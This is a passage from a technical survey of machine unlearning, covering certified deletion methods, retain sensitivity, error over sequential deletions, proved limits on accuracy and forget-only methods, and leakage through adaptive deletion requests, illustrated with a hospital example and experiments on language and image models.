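Comparing the hospital's run with an imaginary one that starts from a model trained without the forget set shows why this works. After step 1, the two sets of weights are at most 2C₀ apart. If both runs then draw the same batches and the same noise, only the difference in starting weights can keep them apart. In one experiment, C₀ was 20, C₁ was 10, the learning rate was 0.01, and each update pulled the weights halfway to zero. Two clipped gradients can differ by at most 20, which the learning rate reduces to 0.2. A starting distance of 40 therefore falls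 to at most 20.2 after one update, 10.3 after two and 5.35 after three, and the bound approaches 0.4.

The bound never reaches zero, because the two runs may compute different gradients at every step. The noise has to mask the remaining distance. Since noise from many steps counts towards the guarantee, each step needs less noise than would be needed if it were added only once, at the start. The later fine-tuning needs no noise, because it doesn't use the forget set and so can't reveal anything more about it. The starting distance is at most 2C₀ however many records the hospital deletes, so ε does not grow with the size of the forget set as it does under group privacy.

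In the experiment with those settings, 30 noisy steps reduced the model's accuracy almost to zero. After about one epoch (one pass through the data) of ordinary fine-tuning, the model was more accurate than one being retrained from scratch, because its weights had kept enough useful structure to help it recover faster.

The next table shows how many epochs a network with 20,000 parameters needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a random 10% of the data was deleted, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

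| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once, then fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The saving peaks at about half and falls to about a quarter at the highest target. It was smaller still in a more realistic test that unlearned only the last three layers of a network pretrained on public data. On CIFAR-100, noisy fine-tuning reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. Private training with group privacy never passed 20% in 50 epochs, even with a permitted ε of 50. Certified unlearning clearly beat private training for deleting many records, but it saved little compared with retraining. Koloskova and colleagues expect certified unlearning to become harder to use as models grow, because every weight receives noise.

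### Why unlearning can need less noise than privacy

Most certified methods borrow their noise levels from differential privacy, which sets them by the largest change that one record could cause in any possible dataset. Heinzler and colleagues call this wasteful, because unlearning has to hide a change only in relation to the retain set that the developer actually has. They define the retain sensitivity of a function f at a retain set R as the largest change that adding up to m records could cause:

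RS(R) = max over sets Z of at most m records of ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖

Normal noise with a standard deviation of RS(R) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε is then enough for (ε, δ)-unlearning when ε is below 1.

Their simplest example is the median. Suppose the hospital publishes the median age of 102 patients, with ages limited to the range 0 to 100. One patient withdraws, and the three middle ages among the remaining 101 are 57, 58 and 59, so the new median is 58. Whatever that patient's age was, the old median lay between 57.5 and 58.5, so her record changed the median by at most half a year.

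Differential privacy also has to allow for a hospital with 51 newborns and 50 centenarians, where the median age is 0 and one more centenarian would raise it to 50. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the privacy calculation therefore gives noise with a standard deviation of about 484 years, which would make the published figure worthless. The unlearning calculation gives about 4.8 years. The hospital can keep the old median, add this smaller amount of noise when the patient withdraws, and meet the same (ε, δ) bound.

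A private algorithm cannot adjust its noise to the data in this way, because two neighbouring datasets could require different amounts of noise, and the difference would help an observer tell them apart. Unlearning avoids this problem because a hospital that deletes a record has the same retain set as a hospital that never had it, so both add the same amount of noise. The calculation must not use the deleted patient's age, because a hospital that never had her record would not know it.

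How much noise this saves depends on the retained data. Heinzler and colleagues also examined the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects a network. In a network of migration data, a few huge values inflated the general sensitivity, so the retain sensitivity was orders of magnitude lower. In a Bitcoin network, the two were almost equal.

For models such as logistic regression, the standard calculation uses the curvature guaranteed by the penalty, λ, and leaves out the curvature from the data. If the retained data bring the total curvature to λ_R, the bound on the sensitivity of the trained weights falls by a factor of λ_R/λ. For a corrective Newton step, it falls by the cube of that factor. With λ = 0.001 and λ_R = 0.01, the noise is ten times smaller for the trained weights and 1,000 times smaller for the Newton step. The difference matters most for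 weak penalties, which developers often choose because they give the best accuracy. On MNIST with a weak penalty, models with the standard amount of noise did little better than guessing, while those with noise based on retain sensitivity came close to the accuracy of retraining.

The result also strengthens the hospital's original reply in some cases. Suppose the hospital made its model private by adding Gaussian noise to the finished weights, and the retain sensitivity is a tenth of the general figure. If the model has a privacy ε of 1 per record, it already satisfies unlearning for five records with an ε of 0.5, so the hospital would not have to change it. Group privacy would give an ε of 5.

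The smaller noise does not necessarily protect the people whose records remain in the training set. The hospital also has to calculate the retain sensitivity, and Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently for large models.

### Errors over a long series of deletions

Patients withdraw one after another, so each correction usually starts from weights that earlier corrections left slightly wrong. The method of Guo and colleagues corrects only for the newly deleted examples and leaves the earlier errors in the weights, so their bound on the total error grows in proportion to the number of deletions.

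Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, study Newton steps that use the full gradient of the loss on the remaining data. Each step corrects error left by earlier deletions as well as error from the current one. They prove that the error stays within a fixed tolerance across all deletions, even when the developer deletes a constant fraction of the dataset and the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. The number of steps needed per deletion depends on what the guarantee has to cover.

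| What the developer keeps between deletions | Guarantee for each published model separately | Guarantee for the whole series of published models |
|---|---|---|
| The weights before noise | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Only the published, noisy weights | 2 steps | 3 steps |

The columns distinguish an observer who downloads one model, and so sees one draw of noise, from one who collects every release. The second observer can combine many small clues, so a guarantee for the whole series needs noise that grows with the square root of the number of deletions, or about 17 times as much for 300 deletions as for one.

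If the hospital keeps the weights from before it added noise, its servers still contain the traces of every deleted patient that the noise was meant to mask, and the guarantee holds only against outsiders. Discarding those weights fixes this, but the next correction must then start from the noisy weights and needs an extra step.

Shang and colleagues ran 300 deletions in a row on logistic regression models with 1,200 examples and 300 parameters, keeping only the noisy weights. With noise set for the whole series, the starting weights for the last deletion were on average about 3,300 times the permitted distance from the retrained solution. One Newton step reduced this to 139 times, and the final weights were within 3% of the permitted distance. In a separate test, gradient descent needed more than 100 times as much computation for the same job.

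This theory also requires a convex loss. It assumes that the order of deletions is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover adaptive requests, in which people decide to have their data deleted after seeing what an earlier model revealed.

The hospital's options when a patient withdraws compare as follows.

| | Retraining, in full or by shards | Private training with no later action | Certified unlearning |
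|---|---|---|---|
| **What it hides** | Everything that only the deleted records contributed | Whether any one record was in the data, within ε and δ | How the corrected model differs from a retrained one, within ε and δ |
| **From whom** | Anyone who sees only the new model | Anyone who sees the model but not the noise | Anyone who sees only the new model and not the noise, even if they hold the retained data |
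| **When the cost falls** | At each request, in computation; sharding also costs accuracy and storage from the start | During training, in accuracy, even if nobody withdraws | At each request, in computation and often in noise; certified removal also costs accuracy from the start |
| **What remains** | No influence from the deleted records, and no protection for the retained ones | A limited influence from every record, with a weaker limit for groups | A masked residue of the deleted records, and no guaranteed protection for the retained ones |

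## What has been proved about the limits of erasure

Certified unlearning masks the influence of deleted records without fully removing it, usually in exchange for less computation than retraining. This raises the questions of whether the remaining influence can also improve accuracy, and whether a better procedure could match retraining without using the retained data. Most of the theorems on these questions date from 2025 and 2026. They depend heavily on what information the deletion procedure can use and what an observer already knows.

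### The best possible accuracy after a deletion

In *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) ask how accurate a model can be after the developer unlearns up to m of its n records. They assume a strongly convex loss whose curvature also has an upper limit, which covers logistic regression with a penalty on large weights but not neural networks. The deletion procedure may use the trained model, the forget set and the full original dataset.

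They measure excess error on new data from the population that supplied all n records, and they assume the most damaging choice of m records to delete. In the earlier coin example, deleting 100 heads from 1,000 fair flips lowered the estimate to 0.44, and retraining could not correct it. A procedure can beat retraining on this measure only by keeping some of what it learned from the deleted records. The theorem therefore also limits how much a procedure can usefully keep at a given ε.

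For a model with d parameters, the best possible error is, leaving out constants,

1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2))

The first term is the sampling error of any model trained on n records, and the second is the penalty for unlearning. Retraining has a penalty of (m/n)², because m records can move the fitted parameters by a distance proportional to m/n and the error grows with the square of that distance. Private training with no later action has a penalty of d²m²/(ε²n²) when δ = 0, because it must hide the influence of every group of m records in advance.

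Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients withdraw and the model has ten parameters. The formulas give these penalties, on top of a sampling error of 0.0001.

| ε | Private training, no later action | Retraining | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0085 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0019 |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.0000024 |

At ε = 1, retraining is a hundred times better than private training and effectively as good as the best possible procedure, since the gap between their penalties, 0.01 and 0.0085, is smaller than the constants that the formulas omit. The best procedure is clearly better than retraining only when ε is larger than d. For its penalty to be a hundredth of retraining's, ε has to be about 2.3(d + 2). That is 28 for this model and about 23,000 for a model with 10,000 parameters, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

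When ε is small enough to give a meaningful guarantee, a developer with a model of ordinary size cannot improve on the accuracy of retraining by more than a constant factor. Corrective methods can save computation, but they do not improve on that accuracy either. Regehr and colleagues tightened the analysis of Sekhari and colleagues' Newton-step procedure and obtained an accuracy penalty equal to that of retraining plus a term for the noise.

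Regehr and colleagues also found an error in the accuracy analysis of *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, whose procedure starts from the old model and continues training on the retain set. The proof assumed that the slope of the population's loss is zero at the point that minimizes the loss on the sample, which is generally false. The corrected error is 1/n + (m/n)², the same as for retraining. This still allows about n√α deletions when the permitted error α is well above 1/n. A later version of the paper corrects the analysis.

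The penalty applies to the worst possible request. If 1,000 patients chosen at random withdraw, the other 9,000 still represent the population, and retraining on them has a sampling error of about 1/9,000 instead of 1/10,000. The penalty is large when the people who withdraw differ from those who stay, for example because patients with a stigmatized illness are more likely to ask for deletion.

### Why no procedure can do better

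The proof is a packing argument, which counts how many different answers fit into a limited space. It uses the simplest task, estimating the average of vectors with d entries.

1. Choose a vector v with a length between 1/2 and 1. Each of the n records equals v with probability m/(5n) and is otherwise all zeros. The true average is therefore (m/5n) · v. With the hospital's numbers, about 200 of the 10,000 records carry the signal v.
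2. Let the request delete every record that equals v, and enough zeros to bring the total to m. This fails only if more than m records equal v, which happens with probability at most 2^(−m). What remains is n − m zeros, whatever v was.
3. Suppose the procedure has a mean squared error of α even after this request. Then in at least three runs out of four, its output is within 2√α of the true average. Now consider many choices of v, spaced so that these small regions around the true averages don't overlap. There is room for roughly (m/(n√α))^d of them.
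4. The unlearning guarantee compares each of these outputs with the same reference, which is what the procedure publishes when it starts with n − m zeros and receives no request. The reference must therefore give each region a probability of at least about e^(−ε).
5. The reference has to be accurate too. The right answer for a dataset of zeros is zero, and every region lies at a distance of roughly m/n from it. Each visit to a region therefore adds about (m/n)² to the squared error, and the total cannot exceed α.

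Combining the last three steps gives

(m/(n√α))^d · e^(−ε) · (m/n)² ≤ constant · α

and solving for α gives the unlearning penalty in the theorem.

The exponent d explains why it is so hard to be more accurate than retraining. A more accurate procedure has to give a different answer for each v, even though all the records that revealed v have been deleted. For the guarantee to hold, a hospital that never had those records must sometimes give each of these answers by chance. Each additional parameter multiplies the number of answers, but the factor e^ε that the guarantee allows stays the same.

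The proof also shows why allowing δ above 0 does not help. In step 4, a positive δ lowers the probability of three quarters that each region starts with. Even if δ is 1/5, which is far too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee, a positive constant remains and the formula doesn't change. In differential privacy, by contrast, many tasks become much easier once δ is positive. Individual unlearning methods can still benefit from a positive δ. The Newton-step procedure, for instance, needs less noise, but that only brings it closer to the accuracy that retraining reaches with ε and δ both at 0.

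For averages, the upper and lower limits match up to a constant. For other losses in this class, they differ by the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which can be large for poorly scaled data. Regehr and colleagues leave open the case of non-convex losses and what is possible when the developer cannot store or revisit the whole dataset.

### A valid certificate for a model that keeps the deleted data

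Regehr and colleagues prove that the limit is reachable by constructing a procedure that reaches it. Let r be a bound on how far deleting m records can move the best-fitting parameters. The procedure uses a radius τ and a probability η:

τ = r · min(1, 2e^(−ε/(d+2)))

η = 1 / ((e^ε − 1) · (τ/(τ + r))^d + 1)

When a request arrives, the hospital does the following.

1. Fit the model twice, once to all the data and once to the retain set.
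2. With probability 1 − η, publish a random point within τ of the full-data solution.
3. Otherwise, publish a random point within τ + r of the retain-set solution.

A hospital that never held the deleted records follows the same rules without a request, so its two solutions are the same. It usually publishes a point within τ of the retain-set solution and occasionally one from the wider region, which always contains the small region around the full-data solution. It can therefore publish answers from that small region, and the formula for η ensures that they are at most e^ε times rarer than at a hospital that deleted the records. The procedure satisfies ε-unlearning with δ = 0.

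For a model with a single parameter, the formulas give the following.

| ε | Probability of publishing a point near the full-data solution | Maximum distance from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | r |
| 2 | 76% | r |
| 4 | 95% | 0.53r |
| 8 | 99.7% | 0.14r |

Suppose the single parameter is the average severity score of 10,000 patients, and 1,000 of them withdraw, all with the maximum score of 1. The other 9,000 average 0.40, so the average before the withdrawal was 0.46. Deleting 1,000 of 10,000 scores can move the average by at most 0.1, so r = 0.1. At ε = 8, the hospital will publish a figure between 0.446 and 0.474 in about 99.8% of runs, including the few wide draws that fall there. A hospital that never had the 1,000 patients would publish a figure in that range in only 0.03% of runs. The ratio is e^8, or about 2,981, which is the largest the certificate permits.

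The published figure is still the old average with a little noise added. Anyone who holds the remaining records and knows that 1,000 people withdrew can usually work out that their average score was at least 0.72. The hospital fitted the retain set, drew random numbers and met a proved bound, but it still published most of what the deleted records had contributed. A valid certificate with a large ε therefore does not show that the developer removed anything. At ε = 0.5 the hospital could not publish the old average with so little noise, because no procedure that meets the bound can make any range of figures more than 1.65 times as likely as it would be without the 1,000 patients.

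The procedure stops working this way when the model has many parameters. With 1,000 parameters and ε = 8, η is so close to 1 that the hospital would almost always publish a point from the wide region around the retain-set solution. The loophole still exists for large models, though. A hospital that publishes 1,000 separate averages could recompute 999 of them exactly and apply the one-parameter procedure to the last. The whole release would still satisfy ε-unlearning at ε = 8, and the last average would reveal the deleted patients' scores as before.

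Regehr and colleagues also raise the concern that earlier papers usually require accuracy only from the model published after a deletion, and not from the model that a developer without those records would have published. Under this weaker requirement, the best procedure checks the sizes of the dataset and the request to tell whether a real deletion is taking place. If records are missing and there is no request, it publishes a very noisy model. This noise allows the procedure to stay even closer to the full-data solution after a real deletion while still meeting the erasure guarantee. With two parameters and ε = 8, it publishes a point within 0.037r of that solution in 99.97% of runs, while the first procedure gets within 0.27r in about 99.3%.

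They write that this behaviour "goes against the spirit of machine unlearning" and recommend requiring accuracy in both situations. This stronger requirement prevents a developer from sabotaging the model used for comparison. But the first procedure also meets it, and can still publish nearly the old average unless ε is small.

### Methods that see only the forget set

Regehr and colleagues let the deletion procedure use all the data. For a language model trained on trillions of tokens, going through even a small share of the data again takes a lot of compute, so developers often use "local" methods, which compute gradients only on the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that increases the model's error on the forget set.

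Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, point out that such a method works without information about the order in which the model learned its data. Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on safety. Models that go through the same stages in a different order end up with different weights. Yu, He and colleagues examine whether one local method can make all of these models match the predictions of the same retrained model.

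The theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than examples. One model learns dataset A and then B, and another learns B and then A, with a penalty in each stage for moving away from the earlier weights. Both then go through t steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set. If the data come from continuous distributions and the test set is at least as large as the forget set, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is eventually at least

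c · (1 + g)^(2t)

where c and g are positive constants that depend on the data, the step size and the initial gap between the models. Two models that drift apart without limit cannot both stay close to one retrained model.

The proof follows the difference between the two sets of weights. Gradient ascent on a squared error changes each model in proportion to its current error. Subtracting one update from the other cancels the labels. Each step therefore multiplies the difference by a fixed matrix that stretches it in the directions of the forget set's inputs. With probability one, the initial difference has some component in those directions.

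Suppose the two models have errors of 0.05 and 0.15 on one deleted record, each step increases the errors by 10%, and a retrained model would have an error of 0.3. The second model reaches 0.3 after about 7 steps, when the first is still at 0.10. The first needs about 19 steps, by which time the second is at 0.92. After 50 steps the errors are 5.9 and 17.6, and both models are useless. No fixed number of steps brings both models to 0.3, and the hospital would have to retrain to find out that 0.3 was the target.

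The last figures also show a limitation of the theorem. Gradient ascent on a squared error eventually ruins any model that doesn't fit the forget set perfectly, so the exponential growth partly reflects the crudeness of the method. Developers stop early to avoid this. Retraining in the original order would produce a different target for each history, but the gap between those two targets is fixed, so the growing gap between the unlearned models eventually exceeds it. The theorem doesn't settle whether unlearning can match retraining when it takes only a small number of steps.

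The language-model experiments are more informative because the objection about different targets does not apply to them. The team fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe questions. Each model had four versions, with the refusal stage first, second, third or last and the other three stages always in the same order. All four versions therefore have the same retraining target once the refusal stage is removed. The team then tried to unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent and two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO.

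The table shows how much the average log probability of a refusal and 20 paraphrases of it fell after one pass of gradient ascent.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.9 | −0.86 |

The same procedure made the 1B model forget roughly 44 times as much when it had learned the refusals first as when it had learned them last. In the 14B model, unlearning made refusals learned last more likely. In 13 of the 15 combinations of five models and three methods, unlearning had the smallest effect on refusals learned last. In the two largest models, the side effect on mathematics accuracy also differed by more than 20% between training orders.

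The differences appeared within the first few steps, and lower learning rates did not remove them. In two of the Llama models, versions with almost identical predictions before unlearning still diverged, so a developer could not have predicted the outcome from the model's answers. Most of these results come from single training runs. When the team repeated the experiment on the smallest Qwen model with four random seeds, the results agreed closely for the first few steps and then spread out.

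In a smaller experiment, Yu, He and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two phrasings of a harmful answer and one refusal for each of 40 unsafe questions, in all six possible orders. They then unlearned one of the two phrasings. In four of the orders, only that phrasing became less likely. In the other two, where the model had learned the deleted phrasing first, both phrasings became less likely than the refusal. They call the first outcome "superficial", and it is undesirable for safety training. But it is closer to the goal of erasing particular examples, since a model retrained on the other phrasing alone would still give it. Triantafillou and colleagues make the same distinction between untraining examples and unlearning a behaviour.

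*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) shows that gradient ascent can fail because the forget and retain sets are correlated, as they nearly always are. Raising the error on the forget set then also damages predictions on the retain set. In logistic regression, the weights can move steadily away from the retrained solution. In a toy example, they end up in a poor solution that fine-tuning on the retain set cannot escape.

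### What a model must remember in order to forget

The results on training order concern particular methods, but Radić and colleagues found an obstacle for every procedure that receives only the model and the forget set. Two datasets can produce the same model, yet the correct model after deleting the same examples can be different for each.

Suppose one hospital has patients aged 10, 50 and 60, and another has patients aged 40, 50 and 90. Both publish a median age of 50. If the 50-year-old withdraws, the new median should be 35 at the first hospital and 65 at the second. A procedure given only the published median and the request to delete the 50-year-old receives the same input in both cases, so its outputs must have the same distribution.

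Adding noise does not solve the problem. Suppose each hospital recomputes the median and adds noise that leaves it on the correct side of 50 in 99% of runs. For one of the two hospitals, the forget-only procedure must land on the wrong side in at least half of runs, compared with at most 1% for recomputing. With δ = 0, e^ε must then be at least 50, so ε is at least 3.9. If recomputing lands on the correct side in 99.99% of runs, ε is at least 8.5. Radić and colleagues prove the general version for Rényi divergence and any number of datasets that produce the same model.

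For some learning methods, a fixed level of normally distributed noise cannot guarantee a single finite ε for all datasets, even if the developer deletes only one example. One such method is the hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Only the examples nearest the gap determine its solution, and deleting one of them can change the solution by any amount, depending on the other data.

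A learner can avoid these limits by storing more about its data, in the extreme case by encoding the whole dataset in the model. Radić and colleagues calculated how much it has to store. Their simplest case is a classifier that keeps only the smallest value with a positive label. In their construction with 1,000 records and a million possible values, that number contains about 10 bits of information about the data. To support exact deletion of up to 100 records, the model has to store about 1,000 bits, because each deletion may require the next smallest positive value. In another construction, the coefficients of a ridge regression are always zero, so they contain no information about the data, but the information the model needs to support deleting any one record grows in proportion to the number of records.

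Forget-only deletion therefore conflicts with private training, which is meant to limit the information a model retains about each record. A model that can exactly erase any record without consulting the data must retain more information about all of its records. The bounds do not rule out success on ordinary requests, and nobody has yet calculated them for modern neural networks.

*Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) considers procedures that see the trained model, the forget set and a subsample of the retain set. It proves that their estimates of the retrained parameters must have an extra error proportional to √(p/k), where p is the number of parameters and k is the size of the subsample. Halving this error therefore requires a subsample four times as large. The error also grows with the weight of the forget set and with the difference between the models that best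 fit the forget and retain sets.

### Unlearning as a guessing game

The limits so far concern accuracy and information. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) instead borrow a definition from cryptography and test for "computational unlearning" with a game between a developer and an observer.

1. The observer chooses a dataset. The developer trains a model on it and hands over the model.
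2. The observer chooses the forget set.
3. The developer makes two more models, one by applying the deletion procedure to the original and one by training from scratch on the retain set.
4. The developer hands over both in random order, and the observer guesses which is which.

The procedure passes if no observer with realistic computing power can guess correctly with a probability noticeably above 1/2. As in encryption, this means that the observer's advantage over random guessing must shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as a security parameter λ increases. The observer receives the weights in the white-box version but can only query the models for predictions in the black-box version.

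The first impossibility result is that when training is random, as it is for neural networks, a deterministic deletion procedure cannot produce a model indistinguishable from a retrained one. The observer has the original model and knows the procedure, so they can run it and check which of the two models matches the result. A retrained model would almost never match. If training is deterministic, the observer can reproduce the retrained model in the same way, so the deletion procedure must produce exactly that model, as deleting a stored example from a nearest-neighbour classifier does.

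This result excludes several published methods, including the certified removal designed by Guo and colleagues, which adds all its noise during training and then makes a deterministic correction. It does not contradict their certificate, which assumes an observer who has not seen the original model. Brimhall and colleagues acknowledge that certified removal with a tight enough bound may be a good alternative when the original model stays secret. The model is no longer secret once a developer has published its weights, since anyone may have kept a copy.

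Losing the game also doesn't show that anything about the deleted record remains. A hospital that retrained from scratch without a patient's record, using a publicly known random seed, would lose because the observer could repeat the run, yet the new model would contain no trace of the patient. The observer chose the dataset and so already knows the record. The game tests whether the deletion procedure leaves any recognizable mark.

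Brimhall and colleagues found the marks easily in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, testing four methods in 128 trials at each size of forget set. The observer guessed correctly more than 60% of the time at every size, more often as the forget set grew, and every time when the request removed a whole class of images. One test compared the models' predictions on slightly altered forget-set images with those of the original model. Unlearned models stayed much closer to the original than retrained ones did. Another test used membership inference. Several methods had pushed their scores below those of models that had never seen the images, which made the unlearned models identifiable. The observer recognized a method for certified unlearning of neural networks in every trial, at noise levels from 0.00001 to 0.1.

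### Why privacy strong enough for the game destroys accuracy

The hospital's original reply fails the white-box game, whatever its ε, because if the hospital keeps its model, the observer recognizes the "unlearned" model as the one they already have. Brimhall and colleagues therefore consider using differential privacy differently: the developer keeps the model but adds fresh noise to every prediction. They prove that this passes the black-box game if and only if δ is negligible and ε is at most ln(1 + a negligible number). An ordinary ε is too large, because the observer can ask many questions and combine small differences between the answers.

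The hospital's model loses its accuracy because the observer may choose any forget set, including the whole dataset, so its predictions would have to be indistinguishable from those of a model trained on no data. The chain of removals that ruled out ε = 0 applies here too. With an ε of 10^(−12) for each answer and δ = 0, removing all 10,000 records one at a time can change the probability of any answer by only about one part in 100 million, so the model is no more useful than an untrained one.

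The theorem covers noise in the predictions, combined with a deletion procedure that does nothing else. Brimhall and colleagues stress that it does not necessarily apply to models trained with differentially private methods such as DP-SGD. It also assumes that an observer can ask an unlimited number of questions. A limit would make a useful ε possible, but Brimhall and colleagues consider it impractical because the developer would have to retrain once the limit was reached. They suggest other ways to relax the definition, such as tolerating a small but fixed advantage or withholding the original model from the observer.

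### Which limits are absolute

Two of these limits are absolute under their assumptions, so more computing power or a better algorithm would not remove them. If two datasets produce the same model but require different models after a deletion, no procedure that uses only the model and the forget set can be correct for both. If the learner is randomized, no deterministic procedure can hide its use from an observer who has the original model. A developer can avoid these limits only by changing the assumptions, which means keeping more data in the first case and adding randomness in the second.

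Regehr and colleagues prove a trade-off between ε and accuracy, and no procedure can achieve a better one. Yu, He and colleagues describe their trade-off as a triangle, in which a method can have at most two of three properties: independence from the training history, equivalence to retraining, and the use of gradients from the forget set alone. Their theorem covers only gradient ascent on linear models, so the evidence for the triangle in language models is experimental. The triangle does not apply to methods that use the retain set or prepare for deletion during training, such as SISA and the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues. The collapse of accuracy under differential privacy is an extreme case of a trade-off, because the guessing game requires an ε so small that nothing useful is left.

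Retraining from scratch with fresh randomness is consistent with all of these theorems, which limit what a developer can gain from other methods. Retraining leaves no influence from the deleted records, meets the guessing-game standard by definition, and has the best achievable accuracy for convex models until ε is on the order of d.

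## What can leak after a correct deletion

Retraining from scratch removes a record's influence from the new model, but other people may still work out what the record was. The old model may have affected who else asked for deletion, and an observer may have kept a copy of that model. The definition of exact unlearning covers neither possibility. Training the original model with differential privacy limits the leak in both cases.

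### When a published model affects who leaves

Exact unlearning compares the hospital's new model with one retrained on D \ S and treats the forget set S as fixed. But an adaptive request depends on what an earlier published model revealed. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tries a new language model and sees no reason to ask for deletion. A few weeks and several updates later, the model starts repeating her personal information, and she changes her mind.

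*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) uses an example with three numbers to show how such requests can reveal a record. A developer publishes the sum of a dataset. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. The developer then recomputes the sum from the numbers that remain.

| Original data | First sum | Who asks for deletion | What remains | New sum |
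|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 | −2 |

An observer who knows how people react, and that the data were one of these two sets, can tell from the new sum alone whether the middle record was −1 or 1. The developer retrained perfectly, and the observer never saw the first sum or the requests. The deleted −1 contributes nothing to the new sum of 2, but it determined which of the other two people stayed, so the observer can infer it from that person's number.

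The same could happen at the hospital. If researchers show that its model exposes one patient with an inherited condition, her relatives may withdraw their data too. Someone who finds that a later model was trained on few people from that family may then suspect that she was once in the data.

Making the first sum private weakens this chain. Suppose the person in the middle always leaves, and the sign of the first sum decides only whether the −2 or the 2 also leaves. Chourasia and Shah treat two datasets as neighbours when one record replaces another, which can change this sum by up to 4, so ε = 0.5 requires Laplace noise with a scale of 8. The published sum is then negative in 55.9% of runs if the middle record was −1, and in 44.1% if it was 1. An observer who started at even odds ends up about 56% sure of the middle record's value, even though the second sum is still exact.

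Chourasia and Shah also prove that exact unlearning can fail in this way when its definition explicitly allows adaptive requests. In their example, the published median is one participant's own number. An attacker reads it and has other participants, chosen at random, replace their numbers with copies of it. When the first participant then deletes her record, the recomputed median is almost certainly still her number. After twelve such replacements, an observer who sees only the new median learns her number with at least 99.9% probability.

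### What a developer's hidden records can give away

Most unlearning guarantees limit what each release reveals, but they allow the developer to store private information between releases. Chourasia and Shah prove that a deleted record can leak through this stored information even when no request depends on a published model.

In one construction, a developer publishes a running count, such as the number of patients with diabetes, with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. The developer also secretly tracks how many deleted patients had diabetes, divides that number by the number of requests so far, and adds the result to each published count. This extra term is always between 0 and 1, so it changes the log-probability of any published value by at most ε compared with an honestly recomputed count with the same noise. But a deleted patient with diabetes still shifts the j-th release by 1/j. That shift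 can contribute as much as ε/j to the log ratio between the probabilities of the releases with and without that patient's record, and the sum of these contributions grows without limit as releases continue.

This construction does not establish Chourasia and Shah's conclusion that an observer will eventually identify the deleted record, because the limit describes the most revealing outputs, and typical outputs reveal much less. For a patient deleted at request 100, with ε = 1, even an observer who collects every later release can correctly detect her record at most about 5 percentage points more often than they raise a false alarm.

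In a slightly changed example, the leak is as serious as claimed. The developer adds one deleted patient's value in full to every later count, and each release still satisfies the guarantee. At ε = 0.5, the noise in one count has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Anyone who knows the true counts can average the errors of 1,000 counts, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.09 and makes a shift of 1 easy to see.

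Ordinary software can retain traces of deleted data by accident. Cohen and colleagues point out that many hash tables, a common way to store records, mark a deleted entry with a placeholder that shows where it was. Some unlearning methods also store partial computations to make the next deletion faster, and these can retain traces too. Chourasia and Shah therefore require a deletion procedure to be stateless, meaning it uses only the current data, the request and the current published model. The Newton steps of Shang and colleagues can meet this condition.

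### Why the remaining records need privacy too

Instead of similarity to retraining, Chourasia and Shah require that the new model's distribution after a deletion be close to some distribution that does not depend on the deleted record, either directly or through other people's requests. That distribution does not have to come from retraining, so a developer who replaces the model with an untrained one meets the requirement. If the Rényi divergence between the two distributions is at most ε, the rate at which an attack detects a deleted record can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most √(2ε).

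No procedure can meet this standard for adaptive requests unless it also protects the records that have not been deleted. The proof combines two attacks. Suppose one test on the original model detects a patient's record with an advantage of a, meaning the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by a. Suppose another test on later models detects some other record with the same advantage. An attacker runs the first test and, depending on the result, arranges the remaining data so that the other record is present or absent. An observer who runs the second test on the final model then detects the deleted patient with an advantage of a². For the guarantee to hold, √(2ε) must be at least a², so ε must be at least a⁴/2. With a = 0.5, this minimum is only about 0.03, but it is above zero whenever both models leak.

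Privacy for the remaining records is also enough to extend a guarantee from fixed requests to adaptive ones. If the people making requests have seen p published models, the total guarantee is

ε_dd + p · ε_dp

Both quantities are Rényi divergences of the same order. The first, ε_dd, covers what the new model would reveal about the deleted record if everyone had fixed their requests in advance. The second, ε_dp, is the privacy loss from one published model and covers what that model could have revealed through people's requests. People base their requests on the models they have seen, so the requests cannot reveal more about the deleted record than those models did. This is why p is the number of models they saw, and the number of requests does not matter.

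With ε_dd = 0.001 and ε_dp = 0.002, the limit on an attacker's advantage is 4.5 percentage points if nobody saw an earlier model. It rises to about 15 points if someone saw five earlier models and 45 points if someone saw fifty. Chourasia and Shah do not recommend relying on private training alone, because it sets the same limit on what a model reveals about present and deleted records. They want a smaller limit for deleted records, and reach it by noisy fine-tuning after each request.

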